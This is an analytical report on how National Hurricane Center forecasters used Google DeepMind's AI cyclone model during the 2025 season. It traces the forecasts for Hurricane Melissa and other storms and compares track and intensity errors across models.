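A count is a good estimate of the real chance only if the ensemble is well calibrated. For example, when 30% of members show a storm intensifying rapidly, that should happen about 30% of the time. Fifty members are also too few to capture very rare outcomes. If each member has a 1% chance of showing an outcome, there is about a 60% chance that none of the 50 will show it. This is one reason Google moved to 1,000 members in 2026.

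### Gaps in the supply

Under the interpolation rule, NHC can use an older run if the latest one doesn't arrive. For example, if the 0600 run is missing at 1200, the 0000 run can take its place. If both are missing, there is no GDMI for that cycle.

GDMI was missing for a longer period at the start of the season, covering the first two Atlantic storms and the first five in the eastern North Pacific. Forecasters could still have looked up the model's forecasts for at least one of these storms on Google's Weather Lab website. The site had opened to the public on June 12, and Hurricane Erick, one of the five Pacific storms, was approaching Mexico on June 18. But NHC didn't have the forecasts in the standard form it needed to score them afterwards alongside its other guidance.

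Cangialosi and colleagues compared only models that were available at least two-thirds of the time at every lead time. They left out the early storms because GDMI was missing for them. When they repeated the eastern North Pacific comparison without GDMI, the official forecast did about as well against the other models as before, so leaving out the early storms doesn't seem to have made NHC's forecasters look better or worse. These scores don't measure how GDMI would have handled Erick.

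### Which version ran when

Google has used several names for this model and its relatives, and it is easy to credit the season's forecasts to the wrong one.

| Name | What it refers to |
|---|---|
| WeatherNext Cyclones | The cyclone model that ran throughout the 2025 season |
| CycloneCast | The same model, in the first manuscript of the Nature study |
| FNV3 | The same model, under the name the public knew in 2025 |
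| GDMI | NHC's shifted average of that model's forecasts |
| WeatherNext 2 | A later update that Google put into operation in October 2025 |

Google DeepMind says that WeatherNext Cyclones ran during the hurricane season, not WeatherNext 2, which came into use in the month when Melissa struck Jamaica. Alet and colleagues support this in their account of the tracker, where they write that the forecasts NHC received in real time came from the same neural network before and after the September upgrade, through the end of 2025.

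According to kashif, the two models have the same architecture but differ in their training runs, and WeatherNext 2 also predicts the wind 100 meters above the ground. Google's developer guide lists the company's specialized cyclone models as variants of WeatherNext 2, which adds to the confusion.

Google has since released another model, which eases part of the timing problem. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext 3* describes a system that makes a new forecast every hour and uses satellite images directly. According to Google, the system still uses ECMWF's analysis.

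## Weighing the model against physics in Hurricane Melissa

Hurricane Melissa formed in the Caribbean on October 21, 2025, less than a month after Google improved the model's tracker. Seven days later it hit southwestern Jamaica with winds of 160 kt, which ties the record for an Atlantic landfall. *2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges*, a presentation by senior NHC specialist Brad Reinhart, gives preliminary figures of 45 deaths in Jamaica, 43 in Haiti and $8.8 billion in damage to Jamaica.

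NHC's specialists had to forecast Melissa from models that differed, first on its track and then on its strength. They explained their choices every six hours in numbered discussions. Philippe Papin wrote most of the daytime ones from October 22 to 26. Times below are Miami time, four hours behind UTC.

### Two possible paths

At first, wind shear pushed Melissa's thunderstorms east of its surface center, so the storm leaned. This made the track hard to forecast, because a tall, upright storm moves with winds through a deep layer of the atmosphere, while a shallow one follows the winds lower down. John Cangialosi described two possibilities in the National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 2* (2025). If Melissa organized as the GFS model predicted, it could turn northeast and cross Hispaniola (Haiti and the Dominican Republic). If it stayed lopsided, it would probably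 stall and later drift west.

Forecasters used the DeepMind model from the first advisory. In *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 1*, Cangialosi and Lisa Bucci put the official track between GDMI and HCCA, the bias-corrected consensus aid. They also looked at individual members of the GFS, ECMWF and DeepMind ensembles, and most of these members kept Melissa in the Caribbean. They cautiously forecast slow strengthening to 70 kt in five days, but by then Melissa had winds of 120 kt.

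That night GDMI's track was slightly west of the official one, and Richard Pasch described the GFS as an outlier in *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 3*. By the next morning GDMI had also turned northeast, and the tracks of a significant fraction of its members hit Hispaniola. ECMWF and most other models still showed the storm moving slowly north-northwest. In *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 5*, Papin favored the ECMWF scenario but placed the official track slightly east of it, "out of respect of the reliable GDMI aid." That night, in *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 7*, Pasch also kept the official track somewhat west of GDMI.

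The forecasters were right to hold back. Melissa drifted northwest over the next two days and never crossed Hispaniola. GDMI's good record that season reflected its average performance, so forecasters couldn't use it to judge whether the model had this storm's structure right.

NHC first forecast rapid intensification on the afternoon of October 22, when Melissa was a ragged 45-kt storm. In *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 6*, Papin forecast 70 kt in three days and 100 kt in four, a 30-kt rise in one day that just meets the definition. He gave physical reasons, saying that the shear was likely to ease over very warm water and that the regional hurricane models strengthened Melissa sharply once its upper and lower parts lined up. His intensity forecast was closest to HCCA, and he mentioned DeepMind only for the track. He had also raised the intensity forecast that morning, but kept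 it below HCCA and the regional models to avoid too large a change from the previous forecast.

On October 23, Michael Lowry, who writes a newsletter on hurricanes, reported in *Melissa Forecast to Rapidly Strengthen into a Major Hurricane this Weekend* (2025) that NHC had never before explicitly forecast rapid intensification three to four days ahead. He credited the statistic to the meteorologist Tomer Burg. Lowry also noted that the official forecast was more aggressive than DeepMind's model (GDMI) and the HCCA consensus, but less aggressive than the physics-based HAFS. NHC's early warning of a major hurricane therefore did not start with the DeepMind model.

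### All 50 members

On the morning of October 23, the ECMWF model forecast that Melissa would pass south of Jamaica, GDMI forecast that it would cross the island, and HMON, one of the older regional models, forecast that it would pass to the north. In *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 9*, Papin put the forecast track between those of HCCA and GDMI.

Six hours later GDMI's track had jumped from the northeast side of the model tracks to the southwest side, close to ECMWF's. Both versions of HAFS shifted north and east because the storm's center had re-formed overnight. Papin took these shifts as a sign that the track was uncertain. In *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 10* he again blended HCCA and GDMI, and moved the official track only slightly south.

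The DeepMind ensemble was much more consistent on intensity. Melissa had winds of only 40 kt and a partly exposed center, but all 50 members forecast that it would become a major hurricane. Papin raised the forecast peak from 115 to 125 kt, a Category 4. He wrote that this agreed best with GDMI and was still below some of the regional models. He forecast 80 kt for two days later, which matched NHC's estimate at that point.

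That night the physics-based models split over which side of Jamaica the storm would pass, according to Jack Beven's *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 11*. The GFS and HAFS had the storm passing east of the island, while the ECMWF, Canadian and British models had it passing to the south, then turning north near or beyond the island's western end. HCCA and DeepMind's model were in the western group, and Beven kept the official track there.

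By 11 a.m. on October 24, every member of DeepMind's ensemble showed Melissa reaching at least Category 4, but Papin wrote in *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 13* that the main uncertainty was when the rapid strengthening would start. He raised the forecast peak to 130 kt but expected a slower start than the previous day's forecast had. He predicted winds of 85 kt on the morning of October 26, but they were 120 kt by then.

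| Advisory | Current wind | DeepMind ensemble | Physics-based models | Highest wind NHC forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct. 22, 5 p.m. | 45 kt | Cited for track only | HAFS and HMON stronger than the official forecast | 115 kt |
| Oct. 23, 5 p.m. | 40 kt | All 50 members reach major hurricane strength; average track jumps southwest | HAFS tracks shift north and east; some regional models exceed 125 kt | 125 kt |
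| Oct. 24, 11 a.m. | 40 kt | All members reach Category 4 or higher | Shear forecasts from GFS and ECMWF data ease | 130 kt |
| Oct. 25, 11 a.m. | 60 kt | About 40 of 50 reach Category 5; average track heads west or west-southwest | ECMWF and HAFS drift west-northwest; GFS is an outlier to the east | 135 kt |
| Oct. 25, 5 p.m. | 80 kt | Four-fifths reach Category 5 | HAFS-A reaches Category 5; GFS now hits Jamaica | 140 kt |
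| Oct. 26, 11 a.m. | 120 kt | Wide range of positions after Jamaica | HAFS-A and HAFS-B reach Category 5 just before landfall | 140 kt |
| Oct. 26, 5 p.m. | 125 kt | 48 of 50 reach Category 5 | HAFS-B hits Jamaica at Category 5 | 140 kt |

### When to forecast a Category 5

In *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 15*, late on October 24, Beven forecast a peak of 135 kt, just below Category 5, without mentioning the DeepMind model. The latest guidance showed a weaker storm than before, mainly because the models brought Melissa close to or over Jamaica. Beven's own track kept the center offshore for about three days, so he stayed at the high end of the intensity guidance.

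The next morning, Melissa reached Category 5 in about 40 of the 50 DeepMind ensemble members, as in previous cycles. In the National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 17* (2025), Papin kept the forecast peak at 135 kt and wrote that he was "not ready to forecast that intensity yet given the track uncertainty." The track mattered because Melissa would have less time to strengthen if it reached Jamaica's mountains early.

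Papin also noted that his 135 kt forecast was closest to the DeepMind average, which was among the highest of the models. That average could be below Category 5 even though 40 members reached it, because members can peak at different times. For example, if one member has winds of 145 kt on Monday morning and 115 kt that evening, and another has the reverse, both reach Category 5 but their average is 130 kt at both times.

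The track forecasts that morning split more nearly between AI and physics-based models. GDMI and ECMWF's AI model, AIFS, forecast that Melissa would move west or west-southwest over the next day or so, while ECMWF's physics-based model and HAFS forecast a west-northwest motion toward Jamaica. Papin set aside the GFS, which had been too far east since the storm formed, and gave credence to the AI models because they had the best track record of the season. But he didn't follow them completely. The AI models were on the western side of the guidance, and he described his track as a little on the eastern side.

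The AI models were right about this. Melissa's center was at 16.5°N that morning and 16.4°N two days later, after moving almost due west over open water. The storm therefore stayed longer over some of the warmest water in the Atlantic.

Six hours later, in the National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Melissa Discussion Number 18* (2025), Papin forecast a Category 5 with a peak of 140 kt. As before, four-fifths of DeepMind's members reached that strength, so other evidence must have changed his mind. The winds had risen from 60 to 80 kt, and an eye was starting to show on satellite images. Microwave images from another satellite showed a ring pattern that often comes before rapid intensification. The models' tracks had also moved closer together, and even the GFS track now hit Jamaica. HAFS-A, one of the two versions of HAFS, reached Category 5 in its latest run, as both versions had done on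 and off for days.

Papin cited GDMI's record on intensity forecasts, the best of any model so far that season, and its agreement with HAFS-A. The two models work so differently that they are less likely to be wrong for the same reason, so their agreement is more convincing than agreement between two similar models.

That night Beven kept the 140-kt peak in *Hurricane Melissa Discussion Number 19* and cited the regional hurricane models, again without mentioning DeepMind. He may well have looked at DeepMind's model, but his two discussions show that a forecaster could justify nearly the same numbers from the older guidance.

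### What the aircraft found

Melissa strengthened even faster than NHC expected. By 5 a.m. on October 26 its winds were 120 kt, up 50 kt in 24 hours, according to *Hurricane Melissa Discussion Number 20*. Then the strengthening paused. Satellite estimates ranged from 115 to 140 kt, but measurements from a NOAA aircraft supported winds at or below the bottom of that range. In *Hurricane Melissa Discussion Number 21*, Papin left the current wind at 120 kt and said that even this might be too high. He couldn't tell whether the pause would last. Because both versions of HAFS still predicted a Category 5, he kept the forecast peak at 140 kt.

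By that afternoon the pressure had fallen by 12 millibars and the ring of thunderstorms around the eye had shrunk to 6 nautical miles (11 km) across. Papin took this as a sign that the pause was over. Forty-eight of the 50 DeepMind members now predicted that Melissa would reach Category 5, as did HAFS-B. Satellite estimates were around 140 kt, but the aircraft again measured weaker winds. In *Hurricane Melissa Discussion Number 22*, Papin set the current wind at 125 kt, which he thought might be too low. Data from another aircraft still supported 125 kt that night, according to *Hurricane Melissa Discussion Number 23*.

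These estimates also affected GDMI, because NHC shifts it to match the specialist's estimate of the current wind. With the simplest shift, starting from 125 kt instead of 140 kt lowers every later value by 15 kt. If the specialist underestimates the current wind, the shifted forecast will tend to be too low.

Papin was also cautious because an eyewall replacement cycle was possible, which the models' agreement on a Category 5 could not rule out. In these cycles, a second ring of thunderstorms forms outside the ring around the eye and gradually replaces it. The strongest winds usually weaken for a time while the storm grows larger. A very small eye often precedes a cycle, and Papin thought one could begin within about a day, but he wrote that they are very difficult to predict with much skill.

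Melissa never had such a cycle. By 11 a.m. on October 27, data from instruments dropped from aircraft supported a wind estimate of 145 kt, according to Beven's *Hurricane Melissa Discussion Number 25*. He still thought a cycle might begin, but didn't expect it to weaken the storm much. His track forecast blended HCCA, GDMI and the other consensus aids, and his intensity forecast followed the intensity consensus. That afternoon, NHC put the wind at 150 kt in *Hurricane Melissa Discussion Number 26*.

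### How the forecasts compared with the storm

The National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Melissa Tropical Cyclone Update* (2025) reported at 1 p.m. on October 28 that Melissa had come ashore near New Hope, in southwestern Jamaica. The estimated pressure was 892 millibars, which ties for third lowest on record in the Atlantic. NHC's final record lists a peak wind of 165 kt at 1200 UTC that morning. Each of the 11 a.m. advisories over the previous five days included a forecast for that hour.

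| Forecast issued at 11 a.m. on | Lead time | Forecast position | Forecast wind | Below actual wind by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct. 23 | 120 hours | 17.7°N, 78.4°W | 115 kt | 50 kt |
| Oct. 24 | 96 hours | 17.5°N, 78.3°W | 130 kt | 35 kt |
| Oct. 25 | 72 hours | 17.9°N, 77.2°W, inland | 115 kt | 50 kt |
| Oct. 26 | 48 hours | 17.8°N, 77.7°W | 135 kt | 30 kt |
| Oct. 27 | 24 hours | 17.8°N, 77.9°W | 140 kt | 25 kt |

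Even these unusually aggressive forecasts were too low. Still, all of them showed a major hurricane at or near Jamaica, and the earliest did so when Melissa was a 40-kt storm.

The four-day forecast position was 11 nautical miles (20 km) off, according to Reinhart. The forecast from the next morning, October 25, put the storm about 125 km from that forecast position, so its error must have been at least 100 km. It moved the storm inland too early, which also explains why its forecast wind was weak. Forecasts normally improve as the lead time gets shorter, so the 20-km error was probably partly luck. The average over the whole storm is a fairer measure, and NHC's average five-day error for Melissa was about half its average for 2020–2024.

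Reinhart also compares the official forecasts with the models. GDMI was the best model for track, considerably better than every other individual model and as good as the official forecast or slightly better. For intensity, the official forecast had smaller errors than all the guidance, including GDMI, out to four days. Forecasters had mostly predicted intensities near the high end of the models' range, and Melissa became stronger than nearly anyone expected. The same approach would do worse in a storm that failed to develop, so this success doesn't prove that forecasters can generally improve on GDMI's intensity forecasts.

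The ensemble's spread was useful for the period after landfall in Jamaica, when the main question was how fast Melissa would move away. In the DeepMind ensemble from October 26, Melissa's predicted position for the morning of October 29 ranged from the sea between Jamaica and Cuba to the waters near the southeastern Bahamas. Melissa was crossing eastern Cuba that morning, near the middle of the range. It reached Long Island in the Bahamas at 2215 UTC that day, according to The Watchers' (2026) summary of NHC's final account of the storm.

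Physics-based models also predicted the track well. Weathernews (2025), a commercial forecasting company, compared eight global models and found that on the day Melissa formed, two of them, ECMWF's and the German weather service's, predicted landfall in Jamaica. The position errors of ECMWF's high-resolution model stayed within 200 km for forecasts up to five days ahead. Forecasters would therefore have had good reason to warn Jamaica even without the DeepMind model.

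The AI models differed in how well they forecast Melissa's intensity. According to ECMWF, some members of its physics-based ensemble predicted the rapid intensification in runs from October 23 to 25, but the ensemble from its AI model missed it entirely. Papin had trusted the same AI model's track forecast. Its failure on intensity suggests that the DeepMind model did better because it was specially trained on cyclones, not simply because it used AI.

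After Melissa intensified, ECMWF's analyses put its central pressure about 60 millibars too high. The DeepMind model starts from those analyses, so its later runs began with a storm that was far too weak. They still predicted a Category 5 hurricane, which is consistent with the explanation that the model learned to infer a storm's strength from the weather around it.

### Google's account and NHC's own

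Google DeepMind says its model predicted a Category 5 landfall in Jamaica five days ahead with 80% confidence. NHC's discussions partly support this. On October 23, five days before landfall, Papin reported that all 50 ensemble members reached major hurricane strength and that many exceeded 125 kt, but he did not say how many reached Category 5. The figure of about 40 in 50, or 80%, first appears in his October 25 discussion, three days before landfall. He compared it with previous cycles, so the ensemble must have reached that level somewhat earlier.

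The 40 members were those that reached Category 5 at any point, including over open water. An 80% chance of a Category 5 landfall in Jamaica would require 40 members to hit the island at that strength, which is hard to reconcile with the tracks of October 23. GDMI's forecast track crossed Jamaica in the morning, shifted southwest in the afternoon, and by night passed south of the island before turning north near or west of its western end. With an average track like that, some members probably missed Jamaica. The individual forecasts from that day could settle the question. Going by what forecasters wrote at the time, 80% is well supported as the chance, forecast about three days ahead, that Melissa would become a Category 5 somewhere.

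NHC has also described its own forecasts a little generously. Reinhart says the center gave nearly three days' notice of a Category 5 landfall in Jamaica. The advisory issued 68 hours before landfall did forecast Category 5 winds, but south of the island. Its table listed 130 kt as Melissa approached the coast and 115 kt after it had crossed, which implies a Category 4 landfall. On October 26 Papin wrote that Melissa would reach Jamaica as an "upper-end category 4 hurricane." By 11 a.m. on October 27, a day before landfall, the table showed 140 kt, which is Category 5, just off the south coast.

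This distinction mattered little for people in Jamaica. Papin had stressed that Category 4 and Category 5 landfalls would have almost the same overall effects, and the advisories described the expected damage as catastrophic either way. The distinction matters more for judging the forecasts, because a storm's peak strength is easier to predict than its strength at a particular place.

Local 10's *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (2025) reported that the DeepMind model gave forecasters "extra confidence" to issue unusually aggressive forecasts. The discussions support this from October 23 onward, when Papin repeatedly cited the members and GDMI's record to justify forecasting high winds. On October 22, however, he had based the first forecast of rapid intensification on HCCA and the regional models. The DeepMind model seems to have strengthened a warning that NHC had already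 begun to give.

### The warning Jamaica received

Jamaica had a tropical storm watch from Melissa's first day and a hurricane warning by October 24, four days before landfall. The warning came so early partly because Melissa was lingering close to the island. Beven wrote that day that any drift north of the forecast track could bring the center near or over Jamaica at almost any time between one and three days later.

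NHC's advice became more urgent as the forecasts became more certain. On October 22 it told people in Jamaica to finish preparing quickly, since strong winds could begin as early as late October 23. On the morning of October 25 it told them to finish all preparations that day, and by that night it was telling them to seek shelter. The expected start of the dangerous weather slipped several times while Melissa hardly moved. People who followed the first message were ready days before the worst winds came, but the wait may have made the threat seem less immediate.

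The Jamaican government opened shelters, closed the airports and sent 30 buses to move people in Portmore, Spanish Town, Rockfort and Montego Bay. By October 27, the day before landfall, only about 1,700 people had evacuated. The government said misinformation was discouraging people from using the shelters. Some people arrived to find shelters closed.

Melissa killed nearly as many people in Haiti as in Jamaica, although its center stayed well to the southwest of Haiti. Rain from its outer bands caused deadly floods and landslides there. GDMI forecasts only a storm's track, wind and size, so even a perfect forecast would not have shown how much rain would fall in Haiti. NHC had warned of flash floods there since the first advisory.

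## How the model was used in the season's other storms

By the time Melissa formed, NHC's forecasters had been watching the DeepMind model for more than two months. It had forecast the paths of several storms better than almost any other guidance, but its intensity forecasts varied much more in accuracy.

### Erin, the first large test

Hurricane Erin formed on August 11, reached Category 5 five days later and then turned north, staying off the US coast. On August 25 James Franklin, the former NHC branch chief, shared a comparison of the models' errors, which Michael Lowry described in Local 10's *New AI forecast model shines during Hurricane Erin* (2025). GDMI had the smallest average track and intensity errors through 72 hours. At longer lead times the physics-based HAFS did better on both, although GDMI stayed close to the best models through five days. NOAA reports that experimental versions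 of HAFS produced one of the first successful simulations of Erin's extreme rapid intensification.

Nolan (2025), in *Weather forecasting is getting harder. DeepMind’s AI just passed a real test*, points out that the three-to-five-day lead times at which GDMI fell behind matter most for evacuations. That is a fair objection to calling Erin a clear win. But Erin was one storm, and in Hurricane Kiko two weeks later the model's advantage was largest at four and five days.

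GDMI had smaller track errors overall than HCCA, but it got the timing of Erin's turn out to sea wrong, and HCCA forecast that timing much better. The turn was the most important part of the track. Forecasters usually measure track error as the distance between the forecast position and the real one, regardless of direction, but for a coast the direction can matter more than the distance. If a storm moving west at 20 km/h turns north six hours later than forecast, the rest of its path lies 120 km farther west, which may bring a landfall instead of only rough surf. A model can make this mistake and still have the lowest average error if it forecasts the straight parts of the track well.

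Lowry suggests that GDMI may have missed the turn because its developers trained it to minimize distance errors. This doesn't fit well with Google's description, in which the training scores maps of the weather and of likely storm centers rather than distances. Many other models also mistimed the turn, so the cause probably wasn't specific to AI.

Google's August 4 forecast, made a week before Erin formed, showed a storm where Erin later developed, according to *2025 Atlantic Hurricane Season in review* on the weather website The Eyewall. It also wrongly showed another storm just ahead of Erin, from a disturbance that never developed. Several other models made the same mistake.

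National Hurricane Center forecasters mainly cited the older guidance to explain their forecasts for Erin. In mid-August they moved the forecast track slightly west at three and four days because of the model consensus, and described their intensity forecast as close to HCCA. HCCA was the better guide, at least for Erin's turn.

### Kiko, Gabrielle and Humberto

After each storm, an NHC specialist writes a report that compares the official forecast with the models on the same set of cases. GDMI's results differ considerably across three of these reports, which cover storms from late August to early October.

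Kiko formed in the eastern Pacific on August 31 and headed toward Hawaii. While it was east of 140°W, GDMI's average track error was 102 km at four days and 151 km at five, against 162 and 247 km for the official forecast (Beven 2025, *Hurricane Kiko*). The official track was too far north early in the storm's life and too far south later. Most of the consensus aids were also more accurate than the official forecast beyond 12 hours, so forecasters would have done better to stay closer to the guidance.

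Kiko passed about 110 to 130 km northeast of the western Hawaiian Islands. GDMI's average error four days ahead was smaller than that distance, while the official forecast's average error three days ahead was about the same size. On September 6, Weatherboy's *Hawaii Unlikely to See Hurricane Kiko Impact* (2025) listed DeepMind's model as one of many that forecast that the center would stay away from the islands, and NHC issued no watches or warnings there.

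GDMI's intensity forecasts for Kiko were poor while the storm was east of 140°W. Their average error at 60 hours was 26 kt, more than twice the official forecast's 12 kt. Both versions of HAFS had errors of about 16 kt. GDMI was only slightly better than the simple baseline, at 30 kt, and about level with the statistical model SHIPS. The regional model COAMPS-TC had an error of 32 kt despite its fine grid. Kiko was hard to forecast because its winds rose to 125 kt, fell to 100 and climbed back to 120 within a few days. Once it was west of 140°W and weakening, GDMI did much better than the official forecast, with an error of 7 kt against 19 kt at 60 hours, although that comparison is based on six forecasts.

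The official forecasts for Gabrielle, which was in the Atlantic from September 17 to 25, were mostly more accurate than the model's. Blake (2025), in *Hurricane Gabrielle*, found that GDMI had the lowest track errors of any guidance at lead times up to 24 hours. From 36 hours on, the official track forecast was more accurate than GDMI's at every lead time. ECMWF's physics-based model was also more accurate than GDMI until five days, when the two were equal. The Eyewall's statement that the DeepMind model "did great" with Gabrielle's track is therefore true only of the first day of each forecast. The official intensity forecast was more accurate than GDMI's at every lead time, and at 12 hours GDMI's was slightly worse than the baseline.

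The Canadian global model had the best five-day track forecasts for Gabrielle, with an average error of 243 km, compared with 606 km for GDMI and 553 km for the official forecast. But the Canadian model had been among the worst for the first three days, and its early forecasts would have given forecasters no reason to trust it. Only ten five-day forecasts could be compared, so its success may have been luck.

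Humberto (September 24 to October 1) was the clearest case of a physics-based model predicting a storm's track better than GDMI at longer lead times. *Hurricane Humberto* (Hagen, 2025) reports that GDMI was the best track model from 12 to 48 hours, and that the American GFS was generally the best from 60 to 120 hours. Both did better than the official forecast. ECMWF's model performed badly, with an average error of 262 km at three days, compared with 81 km for the GFS.

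In Melissa, a month later, the GFS was the outlier this time and ECMWF's model was close to the actual track. A forecaster who had learned from Humberto to trust the GFS would have been misled. GDMI was never far from the most accurate track model in either storm, and this consistency was probably more useful to forecasters than being the most accurate in any one storm.

The table gives average three-day forecast errors from the reports by Beven, Blake and Hagen. The Kiko figures cover forecasts made east of 140°W.

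| Storm | Official | GDMI | HCCA | GFS | ECMWF | HAFS-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kiko, track (km) | 113 | 86 | 113 | 117 | 158 | 140 |
| Gabrielle, track (km) | 138 | 170 | 174 | 166 | 144 | 254 |
| Humberto, track (km) | 141 | 101 | 169 | 81 | 262 | 169 |
| Kiko, wind (kt) | 15.9 | 28.5 | 14.7 | 31.3 | 36.1 | 17.1 |
| Gabrielle, wind (kt) | 14.2 | 19.6 | 16.7 | 22.7 | 32.9 | 15.3 |
| Humberto, wind (kt) | 18.8 | 16.2 | 16.7 | 23.3 | 29.8 | 12.6 |

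HAFS-A had smaller three-day intensity errors than GDMI in all three storms, the reverse of what Google had found in its tests on past seasons. Each storm had only 12 to 22 forecasts at that lead time, and forecasts made six hours apart tend to have similar errors, so these results aren't strong evidence against the earlier tests. Still, forecasters seem to have had good reason to keep consulting the regional models.

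The old tracker, which blurred the model's wind values, may partly explain why GDMI did worse than the official forecast at three days for Kiko and Gabrielle but better for Humberto. Google replaced the tracker on September 25, the day Gabrielle stopped being a tropical cyclone, so the old one affected the forecasts for Kiko and Gabrielle but only the first few for Humberto. It can't be the whole explanation, because GDMI had also done well on Erin's intensity with the old tracker.

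A better tracker didn't help with Humberto's early strengthening, from 60 to 140 kt in 42 hours. The first several forecasts from every model, including GDMI, were too low. NHC correctly predicted rapid intensification in three of its first six forecasts, but none of the six predicted a storm stronger than Category 3. The Florida State Superensemble, another consensus aid that corrects for past errors, was the best intensity guidance out to three days. GDMI was among the better models, but its average error still reached nearly 20 kt at 36 hours.

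### Imelda's turn out to sea

Imelda formed near the Bahamas while Humberto was well over 1,000 km to the east. Some models forecast that Imelda would move north toward the southeastern United States, and others forecast that it would turn sharply out to sea. A ridge of high pressure was steering Imelda north, and the storm's track depended on whether Humberto would weaken the ridge enough for Imelda to turn east.

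Shortly before Imelda became a tropical storm on September 28, NHC left the first three days of its forecast track nearly unchanged and expressed low confidence in the rest. The forum thread *TS Imelda* reproduces NHC's discussion, which describes a split beyond 72 hours among the models and among the ensemble members of the GFS, ECMWF and DeepMind. Because its members were split, the DeepMind average would have been of limited use.

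The model then predicted the turn ahead of the others, according to FOX Weather's hurricane specialist Bryan Norcross. He wrote in *Imelda’s landfall unlikely in Southeast but rainfall impacts expected* that all the guidance showed some version of the turn a day later. Humberto did weaken the ridge, as the Weather Prediction Center's *Hurricane Imelda* describes, and Imelda turned sharply toward Bermuda.

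Once the models agreed on the turn, the main question was how fast Imelda would move. On the afternoon of September 28, Philippe Papin put the official track between those of the GFS and ECMWF. In the National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Storm Imelda Discussion Number 9* (2025), he described it as closest to GDMI but "not quite as fast." The models had been predicting faster movement from one cycle to the next, and keeping the official forecast slower than the fastest model fits NHC's practice of changing its forecasts in small steps.

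The storm moved even faster. By 11 a.m. on October 2 its center was at 33.2°N, 59.5°W, according to the National Hurricane Center's *Post-Tropical Cyclone Imelda Advisory Number 24* (2025). Interpolating between the points in Papin's forecast puts the storm about 470 km farther back along its path at that hour. Imelda was about to reach his forecast position for the afternoon of October 3 a full day early. GDMI's faster track was almost certainly more accurate than his forecast.

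A day after that forecast, in the National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Storm Imelda Discussion Number 13* (2025), Papin sped up the track and wrote that he was "once again" trying to blend HCCA and GDMI. His forecast missed the October 2 position by about 200 km, this time putting the storm too far ahead. Six hours later, in *Tropical Storm Imelda Discussion Number 14* (2025), Jack Beven found that the guidance had become a bit slower and slowed the track a little. He didn't mention the DeepMind model, and his forecast was about 100 km off.

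Bermuda's government had issued a hurricane watch by the afternoon of September 29. Imelda passed just south of the island on the night of October 1, and an elevated station there recorded sustained hurricane-force winds, according to the National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Imelda Discussion Number 23* (2025).

### The storms NHC forecast badly

Cangialosi and colleagues list two Atlantic storms, Imelda and Fernand, with much larger official track errors than the season's strong hurricanes, and two, Humberto and Jerry, with large intensity errors. GDMI also had large errors in some of these cases but seems not to have had them in others.

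The DeepMind model appears to have done better than the official forecast on Imelda at long range. The next part of The Eyewall's *2025 Atlantic Hurricane Season in review* says that the DeepMind model and the British global model both forecast the track very well. NHC's errors were smaller than its five-year average from 36 to 60 hours, so the large misses must have come at other lead times, as in the September 28 forecast. The Eyewall also says that the DeepMind model and some others performed well on Fernand, a tropical storm that stayed over the open Atlantic in late August. These general judgments from a website carry less weight than the error tables for Gabrielle or Humberto.

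Forecasters expected Jerry to strengthen in October, but dry air, wind shear and its fast motion kept its winds to about 55 kt. The forecast was too strong, the opposite of the error for Humberto. The Eyewall attributes the official forecast to aggressive model guidance but doesn't name the models, so GDMI's part in the error remains unclear. Two weeks later, forecasting near the high end of the guidance worked well for Melissa.

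### When forecasters followed the model

NHC forecasters gave the model more weight in their explanations as the season went on. In their mid-August discussion of Erin, they credited the consensus and HCCA. By late September, Papin was positioning his track forecast for Imelda relative to GDMI, though he still compared his intensity forecast with HCCA. For Melissa, he used the model for intensity too. Given the model's results in Kiko and Gabrielle, forecasters were sensible to trust it on track first.

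Some of this apparent growth may reflect which forecaster was on duty. Papin named the model repeatedly, while Beven left it out of his Imelda discussion and two of his Melissa discussions. The discussions show no sign of a common rule for how much weight to give GDMI.

When the models forecast similar paths but differed in speed or slightly in position, Papin usually blended GDMI with HCCA. This limited the error if either was wrong and made the official track less likely to shift abruptly when GDMI's did.

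When the ensemble split into groups, forecasters paid more attention to the individual members than to their average. In Imelda, the split was one reason they expressed low confidence and left the near-term track forecast unchanged. In Melissa, Papin counted members for the same purpose when forecasting intensity.

Forecasters rarely rejected GDMI's forecasts outright. They moved their own forecasts part of the way toward the model's and waited for the next cycle. This worked well when GDMI forecast that Melissa would move toward Hispaniola, and badly when it forecast that Imelda would speed out to sea. Hagen notes that for Humberto, GDMI's forecasts didn't always arrive early enough to be used.

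## How the forecasts scored against what the storms did

GDMI was the best guidance for some 2025 storms and mediocre for others, so judging it fairly requires averages over the whole season, which Cangialosi and colleagues published on March 30, 2026. GDMI's track forecasts were more accurate than the official ones at most lead times in both the Atlantic and the eastern North Pacific. Its intensity forecasts were about as accurate as the official ones in the Atlantic and less accurate in the eastern North Pacific.

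### How NHC scores a forecast

NHC scores its forecasts against the best track, the record it compiles after each storm. It measures track errors in nautical miles (1 nautical mile is 1.852 km). The intensity error is the absolute difference between the forecast wind and the best-track wind.

The best track is an estimate. NHC's specialists smooth out a storm's short wobbles, so even a clearly visible eye may lie 5 to 10 miles from the recorded position. NHC scores a forecast only if the system was a tropical cyclone both at the start of the forecast and at the hour being predicted, so wrongly predicting that a dying storm will survive doesn't hurt a model's score.

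Some storms are harder to forecast than others, so NHC also compares each error with that of a simple baseline. For track the baseline is CLIPER. For intensity it is Decay-SHIFOR, which predicts a storm's wind from the behavior of past storms and weakens it over land. Skill is the percentage by which a forecast improves on the baseline:

skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

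For 48-hour track forecasts in the Atlantic, the baseline error was 191.0 nautical miles, the official error 49.2 and GDMI's 41.4. The two skill values are:

- official forecast: 100 × (191.0 − 49.2) / 191.0 = 74.2%
- GDMI: 100 × (191.0 − 41.4) / 191.0 = 78.3%

A perfect forecast has a skill of 100%, and one worse than the baseline has a skill below zero. ECMWF's physics-based model had a skill of −11% for 48-hour intensity in the eastern Pacific, because its error was 18.6 kt and the baseline's was 16.8 kt.

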